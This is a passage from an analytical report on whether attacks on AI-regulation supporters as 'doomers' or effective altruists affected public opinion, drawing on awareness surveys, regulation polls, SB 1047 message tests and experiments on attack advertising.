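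The word "doomer" also entered neutral journalism. A piece in MIT Technology Review, which its writer introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, opens with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer". He defined doomers as a small but influential community of researchers and policy experts who think AI "could get so good it could be bad", and interviewed several, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. After the November 2026 midterms, Politico ran a story under the words "AI doomers won 2026", which *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cited for several of the results. Politico was using the word as the name of a political camp. Whether the tone is admiring or rueful, the word is hard to use as a dismissal when that camp has won.

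The hostile use continued alongside this one. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), with an alternative headline that began "Doomers worry AI is too powerful". The summary described Democrats as marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the leading AI labs. Four days earlier the same outlet had covered Sacks's view of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, which had set off new calls for regulation. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

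A similar attack came from the left that week. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued in The Intercept that talk of apocalypse distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Critics in Politico had made much the same complaint about Open Philanthropy's fellows in 2023, fearing that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology firms right away.

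All three pieces were about AI companies and their leaders. Their headlines and summaries do not mention the nonprofits and donors who had taken most of the abuse in 2024. By 2026 the companies were a bigger and better-founded target, because Anthropic was paying for political campaigning in favour of AI rules, as Gage recorded. The press therefore never settled on one account of who was secretly behind AI regulation. Over three years, readers could have read that it was effective altruists, left-wing billionaires, Silicon Valley in general, or Anthropic.

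### Whether the attacks rallied the technology sector

Even if the attacks did little to sway the general public, they may have rallied founders, investors and engineers. From the New World reported that academics and startup founders had opposed SB 1047 in open letters with hundreds of signatories. The question is what prompted this mobilisation.

The effective altruism charge probably did not start the opposition, because startup investors and engineers were already speaking out by June 2024, before Pirate Wires wrote about Hendrycks's startup and before Ball and Chau published their articles. Some late signatories may still have come to the bill through those articles, since a signature does not show when the signer made up their mind. General contempt for doomers is harder to rule out as a cause. Andreessen's essay had been circulating for a year, and a founder who had absorbed it would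 have been inclined to dislike any bill from people he saw as doomers, though he would also have had strong commercial reasons to dislike it.

One substantive argument from the technology sector reached the governor's allies. Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would harm American innovation and that its shutdown requirement would wreck open-source AI. The letter from members of Congress cited her prominently. So did former speaker Nancy Pelosi, who said that people viewed Li as California's top AI academic, according to an article quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Neither mentioned that a16z had invested in Li's company. Supporters called her claim about the shutdown requirement false, with some justification, since the Assembly had narrowed that duty in June to copies a developer controls. Pelosi's opposition still made a veto politically easier for Newsom. Nobody has shown that the charge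 about effective altruist money reached the governor's allies in a similar way.

The attacks also did not unite the sector, which was divided over the bill. Three of the biggest developers opposed it, but Musk and his company xAI supported it. Anthropic sent Newsom a lukewarm letter. Astral Codex Ten counted the company as a supporter, but Brice reported that it took no explicit side.

Musk's support looked like the best evidence that the attacks could fail inside the industry, because he was clearly no nanny-state Democrat. He called supporting the bill a "tough call" on X. But Hendrycks, whose group backed the bill, was also xAI's safety adviser, and Astral Codex Ten gave him much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Opponents could have used that connection against the bill, since it was a closer tie between an AI company and a backing group than anything Sacks later alleged about Anthropic.

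Opponents took the scandal over Hendrycks's startup as proof of a conflict of interest, while allies who already trusted him came away trusting him more. Astral Codex Ten put the equity he gave up at around $20 million and said he had gained a reputation for being "incorruptible".

The one survey result for technology workers suggests that they had not rallied against SB 1047. After opponents released a poll with loaded wording, people from both camps agreed on a fair description of the bill. Californians given that description favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with strong support among tech workers, according to Astral Codex Ten. The tech workers were a subgroup of a statewide sample, so there were probably few of them. There is no earlier poll for comparison, so the result can't show whether the attacks had reduced support for the bill. It does suggest that the investors and founders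 on Twitter did not speak for the people who work in the industry.

After three years of ridicule for doomers, the same split appeared in 2026 political giving. Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, the super PAC that had attacked Bores. Gage found that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave to groups on the other side.

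### The officials who were listening

Thin press coverage doesn't show that the attacks had no effect, because legislators and governors have other ways to learn about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than one in 200 voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, even as safety groups and industry groups argued with each other about little else. But an attack on a sponsor's motives can work without many readers if it reaches the people deciding on the bill. Nor does wide coverage show that an attack persuaded anyone.

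Several important officials had contact with the technology circles where the attacks spread. Wiener went to the AI salons, and AI leaders lobbied Newsom backstage at a technology conference. Sacks, a technology investor before he joined the White House, is the clearest case of an official who brought the industry's suspicions into government, though he was making the accusation himself and did not have to be persuaded of it. If Midha was right that many legislators follow what people post online, a tweet like Tan's could have reached an Assembly office the same afternoon without newspaper coverage.

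## How many people have heard of effective altruists or doomers

In the summer of 2024, when the attacks on SB 1047 were at their height, around one in eight American adults said they had heard of effective altruism, but most of those could not describe it. About 99 in 100 adults did not know what it was, so a headline calling a bill the work of effective altruists would have meant nothing to them. Nobody seems to have polled the public on the word "doomer". Support for regulating AI held steady or rose while the attacks went on, though the polls are too coarse to rule out that the attacks had a small effect.

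### Checking whether people know the term

In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the effective altruism movement, 12 percent of Americans said they had heard of effective altruism. But 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", an invented term listed among the real ones. Survey respondents often claim to know things that don't exist, so most of the 12 percent could be people who recognised the two words and assumed they had heard them together.

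To check who really knew the term, the researchers asked anyone who picked "Effective Altruism" from the list whether they had at least a basic understanding of it. Those who said yes had to explain it in their own words, and the researchers graded the answers. To meet the "stringent" standard, an answer had to refer clearly to a core idea, such as doing the most good possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. A vaguer answer that pointed in the right direction met only the "permissive" standard. Copied definitions did not count.

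Grading the answers is hard because people can nearly work out the term's meaning from its words. In the group's first national survey, in April 2022, many respondents wrote something like "finding the most effective ways to help others", and some admitted they had guessed from the words. Others probably looked it up. The survey also asked about "gastronomic realism", a term hardly anybody has come across. Only 2.8 percent of the whole sample claimed to know it, but 10.4 percent of the people who passed the strict test on effective altruism did. Dropping those people would lower the strict figure by about a quarter of a percentage point.

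The checks can also miss people who came across the term once and forgot what it meant. That matters less here, because attackers gain little from using a label whose meaning people have forgotten.

### The surveys from 2022 to 2025

| Survey | Say they have heard of effective altruism | Permissive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (6,130 adults) | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, 2023 (1,000 adults) | 22% | No check | No check |
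| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 (4,890 adults) | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 (about 5,600 adults) | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

Rethink Priorities ran all the surveys in this section except YouGov's. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81 percent of those approved of it. Rethink Priorities called the familiarity figure exceptionally unlikely to be true. It noted that the figure was close to the 19 percent who had claimed to know the term in its own 2022 survey, most of whom had failed the later checks. YouGov had more or less asked people outright whether they were familiar with the movement, which encourages them to say yes.

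Rethink Priorities has the stronger argument, because YouGov's figure includes an unknown number of people who would also have claimed to know the invented Globally Neutral Advocacy. Rethink Priorities' own strict figure may still be too high. One sceptic on the movement's online forum guessed that the true share in 2022 was nearer 0.1 percent. The researchers replied that this would leave only about 50 people who had heard of the movement for every moderately engaged member, which seemed too few. The disagreement hardly matters for judging the attacks, because both figures mean that almost nobody had heard of the movement.

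The researchers refined their checks between surveys, which probably explains the drop from 2.6 percent to about 1 percent. They describe awareness of the movement as roughly unchanged since before the collapse of FTX in November 2022.

The 2024 survey is the most useful one for SB 1047 because its interviews ran from July to September, when Pirate Wires covered Hendrycks's startup, Ball and Chau published their articles, and the bill went to Newsom. If the attacks had made effective altruism widely known, awareness should have been higher in the early 2025 survey, but it did not reliably change between the two.

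No later wave of the survey appears to have been published, so nobody has measured awareness since Sacks accused Anthropic and Leading the Future targeted Bores. Awareness may have grown in 2026, when AI was in the news far more often. A strict count of 1 percent is still the best available figure for 2026, but it is more than a year and a half old.

Awareness is much higher in some groups. In 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to know the term, and it was better known among people aged 25 to 45 and those with high incomes or more formal education. *Pulse 2024*, the report on the 2024 survey, mentions separate work at elite American universities suggesting that awareness there could average over 10 percent. The researchers also expected awareness among young people in Silicon Valley to be well above the national figure, though they had not measured it. Legislative aides,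 political reporters and technology investors come disproportionately from these groups, so the people around a governor could have understood a charge that meant nothing to voters.

### What people who know the movement think of it

Few Americans know of effective altruism, but most who do view it positively. In 2024, 51 percent of those who passed the strict test felt positive about it and 38 percent felt negative. Among those who passed the permissive test, 70 percent were positive and 22 percent negative. In 2025, 65 to 70 percent were positive and 20 to 28 percent negative on either test.

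Only 39 of the 4,890 respondents passed the strict test in 2024, so the 38 percent who disliked the movement were perhaps fifteen people. Nine respondents mentioned FTX when they explained the term, and all nine were negative. That leaves about six who disliked the movement and did not mention FTX. Any hostility created by the fight over SB 1047 would have to be mainly among those six.

The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than people who had not, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 on the strict test. This comparison is not an experiment, so the gap may reflect other differences between people who follow financial scandals and people who don't. Still, Bankman-Fried's fraud is the only specific source of dislike in the data, and it came before all three bills.

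The survey also suggests that the link to Bankman-Fried was the part of the attack with the best chance of working on the public. In early 2025, 20 percent of adults said they had heard of him and 16 percent of FTX, against 4 percent for Open Philanthropy, the funder at the centre of Ball's article. Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known thinkers associated with the movement, were recognised no more often than a made-up name. Chau's newsletter put Bankman-Fried first in its list of the billionaires behind the Center for AI Safety, and his name was the one an ordinary reader might have recognised. But no follow-up question checked these answers, and recognition of both Bankman-Fried and FTX had fallen by two or three points since the previous summer.

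Rethink Priorities is not neutral about effective altruism. It ran an earlier survey of students with the Centre for Effective Altruism, it publishes its results on the movement's forum, and its 2025 report identifies groups of Americans the movement might do more to reach. This bias should not inflate its estimates of awareness and might even lower them, because a group that wanted to flatter the movement would not have criticised a rival poll for overstating how well known it is. Its results on favourability need more caution.

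The most favorable of these results comes from people who had never heard of the movement. The researchers showed them a short description of effective altruists as people who rely on evidence to work out how they can do the most good. It mentioned AI only at the end, as an example of a long-term risk. In 2024, 64 percent reacted positively and 9 percent negatively. In 2025, 57 percent reacted positively and 7 percent negatively, with the rest neutral. Few people object to charities that use evidence, so these results are weak evidence of how voters would react to hearing that the same people had drafted a bill.

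Positive reactions fell by seven points, with the largest declines among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The attacks do not seem to explain this, because these respondents did not know the movement by name and negative reactions did not increase. People moved from positive to neutral, which is not what one would expect if they had come to believe that effective altruists were dangerous.

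### "Doomer" and "AI safety"

No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether they know the word "doomer", what they think it means, or how they feel about people it describes. The same is true of "AI safety" as the name of a movement. Pollsters have instead asked about the beliefs associated with these labels.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Milder versions of the worry are far more common. In *AI Toplines* (AIPI 2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group that favours regulation, 84 percent agreed and 7 percent disagreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster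 reads to them, and this one combines two claims, so the true figure is surely lower than 84 percent. But the gap between the two polls is too wide for the wording to explain all of it.

"Doomer" may therefore be a poor insult for a mass audience. Anybody can guess that it means someone who predicts doom, whereas "effective altruist" needs explaining. But more than a quarter of voters think doom is likely, and they may not hold the prediction against a senator. Opponents of SB 1047 who mocked the fear of extinction were speaking mostly to people who already found it absurd.

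Believing that extinction is likely does not make these voters a movement, because they can still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. Only 6 percent of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two.

### Support for AI regulation while the attacks went on

The attacks peaked twice, first in August 2024, during the last weeks of SB 1047, and again from October 2025, when Sacks and Leading the Future took them up. There is little polling from the first peak. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent said government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21 percent said it had gone too far, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. The survey is a useful baseline, but one survey can't show whether support for regulation dipped.

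One poll question does go back far enough. In early 2026, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and Fox News described that view as largely consistent since 2023. But the question is about the government's competence, so a voter could lose faith in a particular bill without changing their answer.

Several pollsters each asked the same question before and during the second peak, which allows better comparisons. Quinnipiac (2026) asked adults in April 2025 and March 2026 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers from December 2025 and October 2026. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* provides a third comparison, in which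 voters chose between stricter rules and global competitiveness.

| Question | Before | After | Attacks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | Sacks on Anthropic; first months of the campaign against Bores |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | Later campaign against Bores |
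| Stricter rules even if US firms become less competitive (Change Research) | Majority, March 2025 | Majority, April 2026 | Sacks on Anthropic; first months of the campaign against Bores |

None of these figures fell. The increases are only five and six points, and part of each may be sampling error, but an attack that had turned the public against regulation should have lowered the figures. Republicans are probably the most likely to follow a White House adviser, and in October 2026, 61 percent of them wanted more regulation. In a February–March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

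Pollsters with a conservative following got similar answers. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI in September 2026. In a Fox News poll that May, 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI.

Other things were pushing opinion toward regulation at the same time, and they could have hidden a small drop in support caused by the attacks. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) noted that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown. If the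 attacks reduced support for regulation by two points while fear about jobs raised it by seven, the polls would show the same results.

The October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about pace and priorities instead of regulation. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 to 54 percent. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is close to what the people called doomers had been asking for. Labow reported large majorities for this in both parties.

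Opinion on the pace of AI has barely changed in 2026. In February, 63 percent of respondents told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The two polls offered different answer choices, but neither suggests that concern about the pace has declined.

Results from different pollsters can't be combined into a trend, because question wording affects them more than an attack plausibly could. In the first days of June 2026, 45 percent of registered voters told a pollster working for The Center Square that there was too little regulation of AI, 23 percent that the amount was about right and 13 percent that there was too much. A week later, 78 percent of AIPI's respondents chose mandatory guardrails for advanced models, while 8 percent preferred no regulation of the models. The 33-point gap comes from the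 difference in questions rather than a change in opinion. AIPI didn't offer the option of keeping things as they were, so people who were content with the current rules had to choose one of the other two.

These polls are all national, but most of the attacks concerned bills in two states. A shift among Californians in August 2024 would have to be enormous to show up in a national sample. The one good California poll on SB 1047 found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against, but there is no earlier poll to compare it with.

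### How far support could have fallen

If an attack relies on what people already know about a term such as "effective altruist", it can lower support for regulation by at most the share of people who both know the term and supported regulation to begin with. For example, if 1 percent of people know what effective altruism is, and all of them support a bill until they learn that effective altruists are behind it, support falls by one percentage point.

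| Who counts as knowing the term | Share of adults | Fall if all of them supported the bill | Fall if two-thirds did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 1% | 1 point | 0.7 points |
| Permissive count | 2% | 2 points | 1.3 points |
| Claimed, minus the 8% who also claim the fake term | 4% | 4 points | 2.7 points |
| Everyone who claims to know it | 12% | 12 points | 8 points |

The California bill would have kept its lead even if everyone in the bottom row, which counts people who have probably never heard of the movement, had switched from support to opposition. Moving those 12 points would have changed the result from 62–25 to 50–37. On the strict count, it would have been 61–26.

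The realistic loss is even smaller, because most people who know the movement like it and have no reason to abandon a bill it backs. If only those with a negative view switched, support would fall by 0.2 to 0.4 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points, and getting it down to one point would take about 9,600 interviews even with a perfect random sample. So we would expect polls to show no visible fall in support whether or not the attack worked on the few people who understood it.

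Most voters attach no ready meaning to the label, but an advertisement can explain it while attacking. A voter who has never heard of effective altruism can still understand "a group funded by a convicted crypto fraudster wrote this bill". In the Rethink Priorities surveys, a few friendly sentences were enough for most people who had never heard of the movement to form a view of it. Unfriendly sentences would presumably produce some unfriendly views, but only experiments that show people the attack can measure how many.

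The calculation does apply to much of what opponents published in 2024. Garry Tan's tweet about "EA things" didn't explain the initials, so only readers who already knew them could get the joke. Ball's article explained the movement at length, but it ran in Pirate Wires, whose readers needed the explanation less than most. The donors to Leading the Future had the money to teach millions of voters what an effective altruist is, but the group's first advertisement against Bores was about jobs and innovation.

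Voters don't need to learn anything new to believe the capture charge, that Anthropic wrote a law to suit itself, because many already distrust AI companies. In March 2026, 47 percent of adults told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37 percent a year earlier, and 5 percent said they did. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, observed that distrust of big technology companies runs across party lines. The same distrust is a problem for the bills' opponents, because it leads people to want more regulation and may make them doubt an industry-funded super PAC's claims about which laws AI companies wrote.

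The experts' independence might be a better target for attack. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, more than any other option. Only 21 percent chose AI companies. The groups that backed SB 1047 wanted legislators to see them as independent experts, and the story about Hendrycks's startup directly challenged their independence. Voters could have followed that story without knowing anything about effective altruism.

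## Experiments and message tests on attacking motives

Pollsters would need a message test to measure how voters react to an attack that explains who effective altruists are. A message test is a survey that shows people arguments for or against a proposal and records whether their support changes. Pollsters presented Californians with arguments about SB 1047 several times in the summer of 2024, but no published poll seems to have tested the claim that effective altruists or AI companies were behind the bill. The best evidence on attacking motives comes from experiments on attacks against other targets, mainly scientists and political candidates.

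### How wording decided the polls on SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran three online polls on the bill in California. The polling firm Bold Decision ran one.

| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
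| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

Support was 37 points lower in Bold Decision's poll than in AIPI's *Poll* of the week before. Differences between their questions can explain such a drop, but no event between the polls could. Both pollsters finished before Wiener amended the bill on 15 August.

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024), a memo on the Bold Decision poll, prints in full what respondents read. They were first told that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question gave no argument for the bill and didn't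 mention any danger it was meant to prevent. Given that wording, the 28 percent support for the bill is more surprising than the 46 percent opposition.

The line about startups was also misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says opponents gave the wrong impression of which developers the bill covered. Rosenblatt's memo does not name a client. The link to the California Chamber of Commerce comes from *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024), which a user called sl8 reposted on a political forum. The article says the Chamber promoted the results shortly before the floor votes and did not at first publish them in full.

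AIPI also had an interest, since it says it was founded to push for oversight of catastrophic AI risk and to "gauge and shape public opinion". Opponents could have attacked the pollster's motives as easily as the sponsors', because its director was Daniel Colson, the former effective altruism leader. But the question in AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), gave both sides' arguments. It mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons on one side, and harm to innovation, small developers and open-source developers on the other.

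Polls for the bill's backers found even higher support. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey of 1,136 registered voters commissioned by Economic Security Project Action, described the bill as requiring "reasonable safeguards" against disasters such as a shutdown of the power grid. Eighty percent wanted Newsom to sign it, according to the group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The group also cited a California poll by David Binder Research with 77 percent in favour. Support for the bill therefore ranged from 28 to 80 percent, depending largely on who wrote the question.

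Most voters had no settled opinion about SB 1047. People with weak opinions are easier to persuade, so attacks on the bill's sponsors could have swayed some voters.

### The closest pollsters came to a motive attack

AIPI's July question included one accusation by the bill's opponents, who "say that supporters of the bill are fear mongering". The same sentence also included their warnings about red tape and companies leaving California. The accusation is a mild version of the doomer charge. AIPI read the question to everyone, so no group heard the other objections without the accusation, and its separate effect is unknown.

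The September poll left the accusation out, which allows a rough comparison with July. Ball, whose Pirate Wires article had tied Wiener to effective altruism a month earlier, worked out the wording with Colson for AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. In the main question, opponents were described as worried that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models. Support led by 37 points, compared with 39 in July, so dropping the accusation made no visible difference.

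Opponents did better in September when the question asked only whose arguments people agreed with.

| Opponents' case | Agreed with supporters | Agreed with opponents |
|---|---|---|
| July: fear-mongering, red tape, lost companies, harm to small and open-source developers | 57% | 16% |
| September: concentration of power, neglect of present harms, a job for the federal government | 54% | 28% |

The case Ball helped write, which was entirely substantive, persuaded 12 points more of the sample than the one that included an accusation. This is only suggestive, because the news had changed in two months and Ball probably wrote better arguments for his side than AIPI had. Still, the poll was an obvious chance to test the charge about effective altruist money, since the charge's best-known proponent was helping to write the questions, but it didn't include the charge. Colson may have refused it,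 or Ball may not have thought it would move ordinary voters.

The September poll also came close to asking who was behind the bill, in a question that listed prominent people and organisations on each side with their reasons. It named most of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a service workers' union as supporters. The opponents it named were Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and many startups and investors. Supporters' lead shrank to 48–33. Support among Democrats fell from 68 percent on the main question to 50 percent on this one, while support among Republicans fell only from 53 to 47 percent. Pelosi's name probably contributed to that difference, and Musk's may have too. The names therefore seem to have mattered, though the arguments changed along with them. The list also left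 out the Center for AI Safety and its donors, so respondents heard none of the opponents' claims about money.

AIPI also reported results for people who work in technology, the audience that heard the attacks most often. In July, 59 percent of them thought California should take the lead on AI regulation, compared with 57 percent of all respondents, according to AIPI's *New Poll*. Ball's and Chau's articles came out a month later, so this is a baseline and cannot show whether they changed any minds.

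### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later polls asked mostly about provisions. During the fight over the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found 59 percent of voters against a ten-year ban, with Republicans opposed by 50 to 31 percent. The group campaigns on children's safety, and one of its questions said that such a ban could weaken protections for children online. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Massachusetts voters generally backed nine proposed AI rules, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent safety problems and fines of up to $1 million per violation. GBH quoted the policy director of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind SB 53, on what voters were feeling. These polls suggest that the rules are popular,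 but neither reported how voters respond to attacks on the people proposing them.

No super PAC or campaign group appears to have published a test of attacks on a sponsor's motives. Some may have run one, since campaigns now test most of their important advertisements before spending money on them and rarely release the results. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* that one testing company, Swayable, had worked for the Democratic side in every US Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. Leading the Future could easily have tested the claim that Bores served effective altruists before it chose jobs and innovation as the subject of its first advertisement. If it did, that choice would suggest that the claim tested badly, but the group may simply have preferred a familiar theme.

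### Attacks on scientists

The experiment that best separates attacks on motive from attacks on substance did not involve AI. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher, and asked how far they favoured or opposed each one on a six-point scale. Some claims stood alone, and others came with one sentence of criticism. The team then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

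One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The table shows the criticisms of the fictional Dr. Martinez, who made this claim, and the average effect of each type of criticism across all twelve claims. The effects are in Cohen's *d*, the average shift in opinion divided by the spread of the shifts. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Type of attack | Criticism of Dr. Martinez | Students | Adults |
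|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The study had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Misconduct elsewhere | He made up data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Misconduct in this study | He made up data in the foot powder research | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Poor training | His degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
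| Sloppiness | Many colleagues think his work is careless | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Among adults, a conflict of interest lowered ratings by 0.83 points on the six-point scale, and a flaw in the evidence lowered them by 0.57. The difference was not statistically significant in either group, contrary to Barnes and colleagues' prediction that attacks on evidence would do more damage. Attacks on competence had almost no effect on ratings.

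If this pattern held for AI bills, the charges against the sponsors would differ a lot in strength. The story about Hendrycks's startup alleges a conflict of interest of the kind Barnes and colleagues tested, since he stood to earn money if the bill passed. So does Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, if voters believe it. The doomer label looks more like an attack on competence, because it implies bad judgement about risk. The charge about effective altruist donors is harder to classify. Those donors wouldn't profit from the bill, but they have an agenda, and the experiment did not include anyone whose backers wanted a result for ideological reasons.

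An allegation that a scientist made up data in the study at issue discredits both the scientist and the evidence, but it had no more effect than pointing out a missing control group. Barnes and colleagues suggest that once one attack has destroyed people's trust, a second can do little more damage. So an attack on motives might add nothing if a bill's opponents already have an objection that voters accept. This is an extrapolation, because Barnes and colleagues didn't test a conflict of interest together with a flawed study.

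The effects would probably be smaller for a real bill. The researchers chose invented or unfamiliar claims so that nobody would already have an opinion, but many people have a view about regulating AI. A reader who cannot check a study has to rely on the scientist's honesty, but anyone can consider whether reporting a dangerous incident within 72 hours is a sensible rule, whoever proposed it. Dr. Martinez also had no chance to reply, while a bill's sponsor can.

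### How much one advertisement changes

Political advertising usually changes opinion very little. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 49 real advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each experiment randomly assigned about 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either one or two campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. The 34,000 participants then rated the candidates.

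On average, one advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even with a large sample. Attack advertisements did no better than positive ones, and outside groups' advertisements did no better than the candidates' own. *Errata*, a separate note by the researchers, corrects some wrong numbers in the paper. None of its eight corrections changes a conclusion, and one makes the largest effect smaller, with no single advertisement moving a rating by even half a point.

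Nearly everybody already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016. Few people have one of a state senator or an AI nonprofit, so attacks on them may work better. Hewitt and colleagues provide some support for this in their analysis of 617 advertisements that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in lower races that year and 2.3 points in lower races in 2018. People answered straight after viewing, and the researchers expected much smaller effects in the field.

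Hewitt and colleagues also tested features commonly thought to make an advertisement persuasive, including negative tone, new facts about a candidate and appeals to anger. None of them worked reliably, and what worked in 2018 often did not in 2020. The kind of argument alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack on motives will do better or worse than a warning about lost jobs. Researchers would have to test the two against each other.

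### Who pays for an attack

Voters can also judge attackers' motives. In *Attacks without consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which people watched the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. The candidate it was meant to help fared better when a party or, especially, an outside group ran the attack, probably because many viewers did not connect the candidate with it. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov had studied attacks by unknown groups in 2012. A super PAC can use this advantage to make a harsh charge without much harm to the politicians who benefit.

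The advantage can shrink when viewers learn who paid. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) reports an earlier experiment with 1,213 participants and a real advertisement from the 2010 Missouri Senate race, in which a list of the group's five biggest donors and their contributions made the attack less effective. A news article naming the donors seemed to have no effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). For either side of the AI fight, reporting on opponents' money may therefore not be enough. Voters may need a plain list of donors next to the message itself.

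Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested several disclaimer labels on 2,020 people recruited online. Everyone read about an invented state senate race and watched an advertisement attacking the incumbent. The sponsor was either his opponent or a fictional group, and one version listed the group's millionaire and corporate donors. The incumbent's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whatever the label. With the donors listed, his support held up about as well as when his opponent sponsored the attack, and better than when the label said that the group did not disclose its donors. But his support did not differ significantly between the donor list and no label, so the evidence that listing donors makes an attack less effective is weaker than the researchers' recommendation of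 donor lists suggests.

The drop of more than a point is over twenty times the average effect in the 2016 presidential experiments. Dowling and colleagues' participants knew nothing about Erickson except one short description, and the advertisement accused him of raising his own pay and helping companies move jobs overseas. Voters who first heard of Wiener or Bores through an attack would be more like these participants than like people watching an advertisement about Clinton, at least until they heard something else about them.

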